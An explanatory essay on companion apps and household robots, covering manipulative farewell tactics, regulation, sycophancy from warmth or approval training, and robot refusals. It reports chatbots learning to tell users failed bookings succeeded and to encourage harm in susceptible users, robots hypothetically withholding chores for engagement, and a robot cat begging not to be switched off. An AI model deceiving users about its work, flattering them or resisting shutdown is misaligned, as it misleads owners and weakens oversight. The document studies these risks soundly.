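Most of these tactics make leaving more unpleasant, but the robot with the keys deliberately withholds something the person wants. A companion app does this more mildly when it mentions a photograph and waits for the person to ask to see it. Of the tactics in the study, this comes closest to a robot that won't clean until its owner sits down to talk. However, the app creates a new reason to stay, whereas the robot would withhold a job its owner already needed done.

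The researchers tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion chatbot and said goodbye, and the chatbot either let them go or used one of the tactics. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

Staying 14 times as long after saying goodbye can still mean staying only briefly, because people normally leave almost at once. Someone who would have stayed for five seconds would stay for 70. The extra minute may not matter much to an adult with a free evening, but it adds up for someone who chats several times a day, and a parent trying to get a child into the bath will notice it.

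The researchers found that people stayed out of curiosity and out of anger at being pressed, not because they were enjoying themselves. The app's statistics count even an irritated reply, such as "I told you, I have to go", as engagement.

Tactics that discourage goodbyes may later harm the companies that use them. In a final experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others. People also thought the company was at greater risk of legal action. These effects were strongest for needy and coercive replies.

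A company that charges a monthly fee therefore has a reason to avoid crude attempts to stop users from leaving, because it loses the remaining months of payments when someone cancels. It has less reason to avoid a teasing hint, which can keep people talking without offending them as much. A company that earns money from advertising or reports daily minutes of use to its investors may care less about irritating users in either way. The subscription planned for Familiar may therefore be safer than an advertising model in this respect, even though it rewards attachment.

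All of these findings concern text conversations with apps, and researchers have not shown that they hold for household robots. The effects could be stronger or weaker with robots. A person can close an app, but a robot stays in the home and can follow them to the door. But a robot's owner usually wants something besides conversation, and may find it absurd for a vacuum cleaner to object when they leave for work. Studies of robots that plead with people not to switch them off provide some related evidence, but switching off a machine is different from leaving the house.

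### Cuteness and the buyer's guard

Owners might also tolerate a clingy robot because it is adorable. In *House Robots Are Coming*, the law professor Ryan Calo writes that the new home robots, such as Familiar, are "designed to charm their way into your family". He points out that a robot moving from room to room can log information about the people who live there, and that any device that can connect to the internet brings security risks.

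A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices against their own interests, such as a website that hides the cancel button. In a 2019 paper, *Cuteness as a 'Dark Pattern' in Home Robots*, Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argue that a cute robot works in a similar way. They argue that it draws attention to the immediate pleasure of having it and away from longer-term decisions, such as whether to keep a camera in the bedroom. It also prompts an emotional response before the owner has thought about it, and that response can itself become data for the company.

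Someone who bought a plain black box with cameras, microphones and wheels that followed them around and learned their moods would probably ask what it recorded, but they might want to cuddle the same device if it had ears and a soft coat. People tend to treat small, round, big-eyed things as harmless and in need of care, so they may look after the robot when they should be checking it.

Cuteness also makes faults easier to forgive. Angle told IEEE Spectrum that his team had explicitly tried to design Familiar "to motivate forgiveness", because a robot this complicated won't always do what it should. An owner can reasonably forgive a robot for stumbling on a rug, but would have less reason to forgive it for interrupting a phone call every evening, or to forgive the company for raising the fee.

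However, a cute appearance can give buyers an accurate idea of what a robot does. Angle says he chose an abstract bear because people expect too much from a robot that looks human or like a dog. A soft, clumsy-looking animal suggests, fairly accurately, that it won't do chores such as folding laundry. Familiar's engineering also addresses some of Calo's worries. The AI runs on the robot, which works without an internet connection, and connecting to the cloud is optional. But an owner who is attached to the robot may agree more readily to connect it in exchange for new features.

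The lamp and refrigerator studies measured how much people liked a machine, but not whether liking it made them less careful. Researchers could test this by offering a cute robot to a random half of participants and a plain one with identical cameras, software and contract terms to the rest. They could then compare how many people in each group read the terms, turn off the microphone and sign up for the subscription.

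### When conversation is the benefit

A robot that starts conversations may be serving its purpose if its owner spends most days alone. Gallego Pérez and colleagues found loneliness in their interviews with elderly people, and a robot that only waits for orders does nothing to relieve it.

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop companion for older adults. It has a lamp-like head that moves and lights up, beside a tablet screen. It starts conversations without waiting for a command. It might ask how its owner slept, remind them to drink water, or suggest a video call to a relative. Some of this could seem like nagging, but a person who hasn't spoken to anyone for days may not mind.

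The New York State Office for the Aging gave the home robot ElliQ to hundreds of older people and reported in 2023 that they interacted with it more than 30 times a day, six days a week. It also reported a 95% reduction in loneliness. By contrast, many people who received the talking rabbit Karotz lost interest within a few months.

The programme had no control group, though, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from ElliQ. People often join a loneliness programme at a low point, and some would have felt better a few months later anyway. The state agency's attention may also have helped. As with Karotz, people who disliked the device may have dropped out. The 95% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that 95% of people felt a little less lonely or that everyone's loneliness fell by 95%, which would be a much larger effect.

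A fairer test would be relatively cheap to run wherever there is a waiting list. The agency could randomly choose half of the applicants to receive ElliQ immediately and give it to the rest six months later, comparing the two groups' loneliness just before the second group's devices arrived. It should also count visits and phone calls with other people. The 30 daily interactions would look like a benefit if this contact had increased or stayed the same, but if it had fallen, ElliQ might have been taking up time that users previously spent with friends.

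High engagement can mean that an older person enjoys ElliQ or that a toy discourages a child from leaving. The device's response to a goodbye is more useful for telling these cases apart. A companion can talk all morning and still say "Have a lovely time" when its owner leaves for a card game. A company confident that people enjoy its product has little reason to make it respond differently.

### Rules in China, California and the European Union

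Governments have begun to regulate companion software, and China has gone furthest in protecting users' ability to leave a conversation. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft required companies offering emotional companionship to give users an easy way to leave, without obstruction, and to stop the service when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or saying a keyword. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred companies from designing services to create dependence or replace human contact. A company would need to check these duties against the final text.

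The draft rules covered services that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally through text, images, sound or video. This definition does not depend on whether the service has a body, so a talking toy or a chatty home robot fits it. Familiar is a harder case, because it imitates an animal-like creature and communicates mostly by moving. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner would fall outside the rules, even if it seemed to have moods.

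California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems with a natural language interface that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Companies must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If the company knows the user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The law does not forbid chatbots from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which encourage compulsive use, but legislators removed that provision.

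SB 243 has no general exemption for robots. It exempts a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice assistant, if the speaker doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses. Miko 3 and ElliQ would therefore probably count as companion chatbots, while a vacuum cleaner that announces a full bin would not. Familiar could argue that a robot that never speaks has no human-like responses to regulate. California has prepared a separate pause on sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16, starting on 1 January 2027, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), a post on the toy industry blog toynews-online.biz.

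Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. Both bans apply only when the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

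The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system, so it applies to robots and toys as well as apps. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 give the example of a toy that keeps children interested by rewarding them for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing the furniture. Most of the goodbyes described here would not meet the requirement of significant harm. A robot that delays someone for a minute with a sad look is probably legal, but one that regularly kept a lonely child awake past midnight might not be. A home robot that refused to clean until its user chatted with it would probably be legal too, unless the user was frail enough that a dirty floor could seriously harm them.

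## Language models trained for warmth or approval

A talking robot usually generates its speech with a language model, and in some newer robots the same model also decides what the machine does next. Training that model to be pleasant can make the robot less dependable. The main danger is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. If an owner said, "The dust bin's empty, isn't it?", a sycophantic robot would agree even if its sensor showed a full bin, and would then run without picking up any dirt.

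A company can make a model pleasant by training it to imitate warm replies, but this can also pass on bad habits that tend to come with a warm manner. The company can also have the model try different replies and reward the ones that users like or that keep them talking, which can produce habits that nobody demonstrated to the model.

### Five models with a warmer manner

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute tested language models trained to imitate warmth. Their July 2025 preprint was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), is more cautious, with "can" in its title.

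The researchers used five models: Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o, and a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. All five are now old. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies, a technique called supervised fine-tuning.

Under the preprint's rewriting instructions, GPT-4o had to keep every fact unchanged, write as if to a trusted friend, offer reassurance and validate people's feelings. The last instruction may have mattered, because validating a feeling can easily turn into endorsing the belief behind it.

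The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers. The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets.

| Subject of the questions | Extra wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

Error rates, originally between 4% and 35%, rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions, since none of the four averages reaches 10.

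The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

The gap also widened when users stated false beliefs. The researchers added remarks such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. With such remarks, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the message was also emotional. An owner who says, "I've had an awful day, but I'm sure I turned the iron off," is expressing both emotion and a belief that may be false. The robot needs to contradict them if its camera shows that the iron is on.

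Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to test whether warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but the error rate was still 7 points higher after controlling for length.

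In the most important check, researchers trained three of the five models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, caused smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy than training it to be warm.

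### Whether warmth or retraining did the damage

In an October 2026 rebuttal, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue that retraining a model on casual conversations of any tone can make it worse at exam-style questions. To test this, they retrained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. They trained one version of each model to imitate the original replies and another to imitate warm rewrites.

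The original replies lowered scores about as much as the warm ones did. Averaged over the three models, scores fell by 7 points on common falsehoods, 7 on trivia and 5 on medicine with the original replies, compared with 6, 7 and 5 with the warm replies.

This is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which retraining barely harmed. Model size may partly explain the difference, because Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the cold training used much larger ones. Cold replies also differ from unaltered ones, and learning to be direct and concise might help a model answer factual questions, which would hide some of the damage from retraining. Training the larger models on unaltered replies would help test these explanations.

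The rebuttal's other main experiment suggests that warmth is partly to blame. The researchers built two versions of a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were direct for mathematics, firm where a user might be seeking agreement, professional for medicine, and warm only for emotional support. With the all-warm version, the Llama model kept its score on common falsehoods and lost only one point in mathematics.

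Honesty under pressure was another matter. This test checks whether a model contradicts, when pushed, the answer it gives when nobody is pushing it.

| Honesty score | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The test has only 125 questions, so the difference between the two DeepSeek versions could be due to chance, but the other two differences are less likely to be. A robot that sounds warm when comforting a crying child and neutral when telling a parent that the bin is full may therefore be better than one that always sounds warm.

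### When minutes of conversation earn points

Reinforcement learning needs no warm examples, only a score. A company that wants its robot to do chores and also hold its owner's attention could train it to choose the behaviour that maximises this total:

S + λE

S is task success, the share of chores the robot completes properly. E is the average minutes of engagement per chore, and λ (lambda) is the weight on engagement. The formula resembles the one for Apple's lamp, where E stood for expression.

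Suppose a terse robot completes 95% of its chores and talks for 2 minutes per chore, while a chatty one completes 90% and talks for 12 minutes. The chatty robot gains 10λ from the extra conversation and loses 0.05 from the extra failures, so it scores higher when λ exceeds 0.005.

Even a weight of 0.005 on minutes can matter, because S can never exceed 1 while the minutes can keep adding up. If a household asks for two chores a day, the chatty robot would fail about 73 times a year and the brief one about 37.

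A third robot could do better than both by waiting on its dock until its owner has chatted for ten minutes longer than the brief robot needs, and then cleaning just as well.

| Robot | S | E | Total if λ = 0.001 | Total if λ = 0.005 | Total if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.95 | 2 | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Chatty | 0.90 | 12 | 0.912 | 0.960 | 1.020 |
| Withholds cleaning until its owner chats | 0.95 | 12 | 0.962 | 1.010 | 1.070 |

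The withholding robot scores higher than the brief one at any engagement weight above zero, because S measures whether the floor got clean but not how long the owner waited. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a company worried about strategic withholding should count delay against task success or leave engagement out of a vacuum cleaner's score.

A robot could learn to withhold service without anyone intending it. It might happen to ask about its owner's day before starting to clean. If the conversation raises its score, training makes the robot more likely to do this again. After thousands of rounds, it may routinely put off cleaning. Companion apps' manipulative farewell messages could arise in the same way.

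Companies already use engagement in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a language model optimised for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Over nine months, engagement rose and the model broke its instructions 78% less often, so optimising for engagement doesn't always make a model worse at following instructions. But one version had become better suited to the software used to predict people's preferences than to people's actual preferences. It beat its rival 70.7% of the time according to that software, while actual engagement fell.

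A therapy-like chatbot in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) is scored partly on the predicted probability that a user will come back. This signal would be ambiguous for a household robot, because an owner might come back to ask for another chore or to ask why the last one wasn't done.

### Telling users that a failed booking had worked

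In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users. They started with a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

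In one scenario, the user wanted to book a flight or something similar, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often told users the booking had succeeded.

An owner at work can't see whether the robot has vacuumed under the bed, and may give a thumbs-up to "All done!" and a thumbs-down to "I couldn't get under the bed." A robot that learns from those ratings would learn to report success even when it had failed. The cause might be as simple as a slipper in the way, but the owner wouldn't know to move it.

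The researchers tried to prevent such behaviour by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot started talking users out of booking instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A household robot might similarly ask, "Are you sure the bedroom needs doing today?" An owner would find this harder to spot than a false claim about a clean floor, because it sounds like helpful advice.

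Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. In therapy-like conversations, they made 2% of the simulated users give high ratings when the chatbot encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. Background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

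A company that checked average conversations would probably miss this. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety examples during training didn't reliably help, even when they made up 75% of the data.

For a household robot, the susceptible user might be someone who lives alone and gives top ratings to every long conversation. The robot could delay that person's cleaning while working promptly for a busy family next door. A reviewer who tested it in an office for two weeks would not see the delays.

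The experiment had no real users, and the researchers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble. They also found harmful behaviour in larger models from another family, Gemma 2, so it was not limited to one small model. The results show that training for approval can produce harmful behaviour when approval is easy to exploit, but they do not measure how often products behave this way.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

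OpenAI encountered a milder form of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The updated model's replies flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

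OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

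The users' approval was misleading because sycophancy itself increases approval. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A review, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), cites a study in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did.

User ratings still contain useful information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An owner who gives one after finding rice under the table is reporting a mess that the robot's sensors may have missed. Relying on ratings becomes a problem when a company treats the absence of complaints as proof that the floor is clean.

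### Warm and accurate at the same time

GPT-4o and Llama 3 have been superseded, so it matters whether newer models have the same problem. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Software played a user who pushed for agreement over five messages, for example by insisting that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. The researchers scored sycophancy separately from coldness, which in their test mostly meant ignoring or misrepresenting what the user said about their feelings.

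With ordinary instructions, the models showed sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. The researchers favoured scenarios in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed, so these figures don't describe everyday use. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a robot that answers honestly at first may still give way when its owner repeats the question.

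The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. This reduced sycophancy in all eight but made them colder. For four models, they also wrote instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table gives the results for two of these four.

| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
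| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | No more than 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | Under 2% |

Current models can therefore be much less sycophantic without turning cold, although asking for warmth still has a drawback. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the combined instructions by hand to do well on their own test, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. They changed only the instructions, and write that no one has yet established a way to train sycophancy out of a model.

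The 2026 training experiments had mixed results. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports training that made models both warmer and safer, with a modest drop in general knowledge. With tone matched to subject, the Llama model in the rebuttal resisted sycophancy on only 9.6% of test questions, up from 3.7%. In a single preliminary run, Shi and colleagues rewarded a different small model for empathy, and it became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

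Warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate because they are linked inside the models. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tested adjusting a model's traits by pushing its internal activity in particular directions. Pushing it away from sycophancy also made the model less warm, even after the researchers had removed the overlap between the directions for the two traits. A company can probably reduce the trade-off between warmth and accuracy, but nobody has shown that training can eliminate it.

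### From answering questions to cleaning floors

All of these experiments used text, and the problem could be better or worse in a robot that does chores. In some robots, the language model only talks, while separate software controls movement and cleaning. Warmth could then make the robot's reports less accurate without making its cleaning worse. If the language model also chooses actions, a mistaken "yes, the kitchen's done" could lead the robot to skip the kitchen.

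*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) gave personalities to language models working in teams. The personalities changed how the models talked in every task, but whether they changed the results depended on how the task was organised. In programming tasks, raising or lowering conscientiousness had no significant effect on how much the teams completed. This is mildly reassuring about the robot with low conscientiousness that might forget its chores, although programming is quite different from housework.

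A household robot also has good reasons to believe its owner. An owner who says the mop is now in the garage is usually right, and a robot trained never to defer would keep looking in the cupboard. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that the parts of a model that support deference to users also help it use new information in general. They warn that reducing sycophancy could therefore make a model worse at accepting useful corrections, and they recommend measuring both effects.

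Unlike most chatbots, a robot can check a user's claim by going to look. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) studies this in a text-only simulated household, where a software agent has to decide whether to accept a user's correction and can check the facts first. Checking takes time, so a robot shouldn't do it for every minor claim, such as where the mop is. But it should probably check when a mistake could be dangerous, such as when a user says the iron is off.

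A test with a real robot could close much of the gap. Researchers would run one robot with four versions of its language model: the original, one retrained on ordinary replies, one retrained on warm replies, and one rewarded for high user ratings. Each version would do the same chores in the same furnished flat. Users would give an order either alone or with a false belief ("I've already done under the bed"), a true correction or a sad remark.

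An inspector who didn't know which version was running would check the floor and compare it with the robot's report. The researchers would also record how long the robot took to start, how long it talked and how highly people rated it. Physical failures, such as a missed turn or a jammed brush, could also leave dirt behind, so the researchers would need to log them separately.

A test would need about 430 chores per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 95% to 90% at the usual 5% significance level. At 20 chores a day in total, testing all four versions would take about 86 days. If the warm robot did worse than the original but no worse than the one retrained on ordinary replies, the retraining itself would be a more likely cause than the warmth. If the robot rewarded for ratings got the best ratings but left the dirtiest floors, its makers would know not to rely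 on ratings alone.

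## Machines that decline orders or object to being switched off

A robot trained to maximise a badly chosen score could learn to put off cleaning until its owner chatted with it. A designer could also build in that behaviour deliberately, and a design student once came close to doing so with a toaster.

### A toaster that looked for a new home

Brad is an internet-connected toaster that behaves as if it craves making toast. Italian designer Simone Rebaudengo created it as part of his master's degree at Delft University of Technology, according to New Atlas. The project, Addicted Products, depicts a future in which people host products instead of owning them. In that future, a product used less than its neighbours can leave for another house, according to Animal New York.

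Many people know Brad only from a short film, which Animal New York calls a "mockumentary", but Rebaudengo also built five real toasters and sent them to homes, offices and studios around London. He describes them in *Addicted Products*, an entry for the Interaction Design Association (IxDA) awards. Each toaster was online and had a motor that moved its lever. It showed its state only by how fast and how often the lever moved, because Rebaudengo didn't want an "uncanny" talking product. People could sign up as hosts on a website, and a toaster that wasn't getting enough use could try to contact them.

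Rebaudengo calls this a "real, fictional service". The toasters, the website and the hosts were real, but he had programmed the toasters to act unhappy. He writes that they spent many weeks comparing themselves with one another, complaining and looking for new owners. He doesn't say how many changed homes or how much of the moving he arranged himself.

Some hosts talked to their toasters on Twitter, while others got annoyed and disconnected them. Offices held parties to get more toast made, or cheated by making several fake toasts in a row. Rebaudengo received frightened emails asking how to avoid losing a toaster, and offers of a "premium fee" to keep one. He also tried and failed to place a toaster in the British prime minister's home in 2011, according to IxDA's *Simone Rebaudengo*.

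A company looking only at the usage data would have seen an office that was suddenly mad about toast.

Comparing toasters with one another also makes some complaints unavoidable. Suppose five toasters make 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 rounds of toast a week, and each complains if it falls below the average of 6. The toasters making 2 and 4 rounds will complain. If every household then doubles its toast, the average rises to 12 and the same two still complain. Rebaudengo's rule may have been different, but any rule that requires each household to keep up with the others has this problem.

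Rebaudengo suggested, among other possibilities, that an addicted product might eventually stop working, but he doesn't report that any toaster refused to toast. The worst Brad could do was leave. A designer could turn this into strategic withholding by changing only the last step, so that the toaster stayed cold until its host sent it a friendly message. The project therefore shows that a designer could use cheap parts to make a machine that withholds work, but not that withholding can arise by itself, because Rebaudengo chose the craving and wrote the resulting behaviour.

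None of the studies of the Roomba, Karotz or ElliQ reports a household product that withheld a chore to gain attention. The toys that discouraged goodbyes had no chores to withhold. SwitchBot withholds some of its robot pet's features from owners who don't subscribe, but it does so to make money. The closest case is a laboratory experiment in which the insistent robot in the simulated hospital storeroom stored people's questions until they turned to face it. However, none of these researchers was looking for withholding, and an owner who encountered it would probably report it as a fault.

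### Five checks before saying no

A household robot that obeyed every order would be dangerous, so it needs a way to decide when to decline. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) describe software they developed for this at Tufts University. They list five conditions an order must meet before a robot should accept it. The table applies these conditions to the order "Mop the kitchen floor", with invented problems and replies.

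| Check | A possible problem | A useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot know how? | It has no mopping program | "I can't mop yet. You can add mopping in the app." |
| Is it physically able? | Its water tank is empty | "Please fill my tank." |
| Can it do it now? | It is clearing up broken glass in the hall | "I'll start in ten minutes, after the glass." |
| Does its role oblige it to? | A visiting child gave the order | "Please ask Anna to confirm." |
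| Is it permitted to? | A baby is crawling across the floor | "I'll start when someone has picked up the baby." |

The robot says "Okay" and mops if it has a mopping program, a full tank and nothing more urgent to do, and if Anna gives the order while the baby is in bed.

The ability check can also lead a robot to decline a task that its body can't perform. For example, a language model controlling a delivery robot declined a task because the robot had no arms.

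Briggs and Scheutz's software runs the checks in a different order from the list. It first determines whether the person has given an order at all, since "Could you mop the kitchen?" is literally a question. It then looks for a stored plan, and after that checks role and permission. It finds out whether it can carry out the task only after starting it.

The step about role and permission follows a logical rule:

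obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α (alpha) is the robot and φ (phi) is what the person wants done. "Obl" means the robot is obliged to do something, and "per" means it is permitted to. The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The robot therefore adopts mopping as a goal if its role obliges it to mop and it is not permitted to leave the floor unmopped. It is permitted to do so if mopping is unsafe, which the software takes to mean that mopping might harm anyone, including the robot.

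Roles come in two levels. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give certain others. At home, a guest might be allowed to tell the robot to mop the kitchen, but only the owner could tell it to erase its map of the house.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the software on Nao, a small humanoid robot, which stood facing the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, the robot began the task, but its sonar detected nothing to stand on, and it replied that it couldn't because there was "no support ahead". The person repeated the order, and the robot said that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked.

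The robot accepted the first order but failed to carry it out, giving up when the sonar reading came back. It refused the second order. The missing floor was by then in its memory, so the permission check blocked the order before the robot attempted anything. The failure and the refusal would have looked the same to someone watching, because the robot stood still both times.

The robot's first answer was useful because it explained the problem, which let the person promise to catch it. The software's default reply when it has no specific reason to give, "Sorry, I cannot do that", would have left the person guessing. But the robot accepted the promise without any way to check that someone would catch it. A child who thought it would be funny to see the robot fall could have made the same promise.

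The demonstration shows only that the method can work. Briggs and Scheutz wrote the robot's safety explanations by hand and left tests with ordinary users to later work. They also expect that robots will be unable to match human judgement on all five conditions for the foreseeable future. A modern language model could phrase the explanations more flexibly, but it could also give a reason unrelated to why the robot stopped.

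A robot that waits for a chat before cleaning would pass all five checks, since it knows how to clean, is able to, has the time, takes orders from its owner and would harm nobody. So if a robot passes every check and the floor stays dirty, its owner has reason to suspect a fault or withholding. Timing is the easiest check to abuse. If a designer ranked conversation above mopping, the robot could truthfully say that it couldn't mop right now. This would be harder to hide if the robot also had to say what it was doing instead and when it would start mopping.

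### How a refusal sounds

People judge a robot by how it refuses an order as well as by whether it should have refused. In a later paper, *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue that robots that understand language will inevitably receive orders that could harm people, and must be able to reject them. They treat how to phrase a rejection as a separate problem.

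Experiments by members of the same group suggest that the bluntness of a refusal should roughly match the seriousness of the order. When the two didn't match, people found the robot too harsh or too polite, and liked it less. At home, a robot that replied "That would be wrong" when asked to vacuum the hall during a neighbour's nap would sound far too harsh. "I'd rather not, if that's all right" would be much too mild a reply to someone who told it to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, which produces a poisonous gas.

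Most of the Dutch interviewees wanted a polite vacuum cleaner, and politeness is fine for announcing a full dust bin. But if the robot is equally gentle about everything, people can't tell from its manner that a warning about bleach matters more. A company could let the robot drop its usual manner for serious warnings.

People can like the way a robot refuses an order and still not act on the refusal. For example, a robot might refuse so pleasantly that nobody minds, but fail to get anyone to move a baby who needs to be moved.

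### A chatbot that can end the conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave two of its models the ability to end a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the feature was for extreme cases in which people kept making harmful requests or being abusive. Claude could use it only after several attempts to redirect the conversation had failed, or when the user asked it to end the chat. Anthropic told the models not to use it when someone might be about to harm themselves or another person.

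Anthropic's main reason was the model's possible welfare. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and what Anthropic called "apparent distress" with users who wanted harmful content. In simulations where it could end such conversations, it tended to do so. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, but regarded this as an easy precaution in case it did.

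The tests can't show whether Claude feels anything. A language model learns from text by people, who express distress when abused, so it could produce similar words whether or not it felt distress. Anthropic's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because even a small chance that the feature prevents suffering could justify it if it barely inconveniences users.

Users seem to lose little when Claude ends a conversation. They can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there, and their other conversations aren't affected. *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, published by The Decoder, describes a reporter's attempt to provoke the model into ending a conversation, but the model kept chatting. One attempt is little evidence of how often the feature works, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's statement that most people would never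 encounter it.

Ending a conversation like this is a refusal rather than strategic withholding, because Claude doesn't offer to continue in exchange for an apology or more attention. It also reduces engagement, which is almost the opposite of what the companion apps did by discouraging goodbyes.

A household robot that could end conversations with abusive users, as a chatbot might, would need an extra safeguard. Someone who loses a chatbot conversation after swearing can open a new one, but a robot's owner might lose a mopped floor or help getting out of a chair. It would be fairer to let the robot stop talking but keep doing ordinary chores. It would also have to keep listening for orders such as "stop", which people are especially likely to shout.

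### Switching off a cat that begs

In some experiments, researchers have made robots object to being switched off. *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) used iCat, the robotic cat that Philips also tried as a television assistant. The paper's title comes from the song that the computer HAL sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey* as an astronaut shuts it down.

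Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with iCat as a partner. The robot gave either good or poor suggestions, and was either agreeable, kindly asking if it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn. An experimenter in another room controlled it. Participants knew from their instructions that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards and this would erase its memory and personality forever.

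When the order to switch iCat off came over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to beg. The participant had to turn a dial to switch it off, and the robot's speech slowed as the dial turned. Turning the dial back sped its speech up again.

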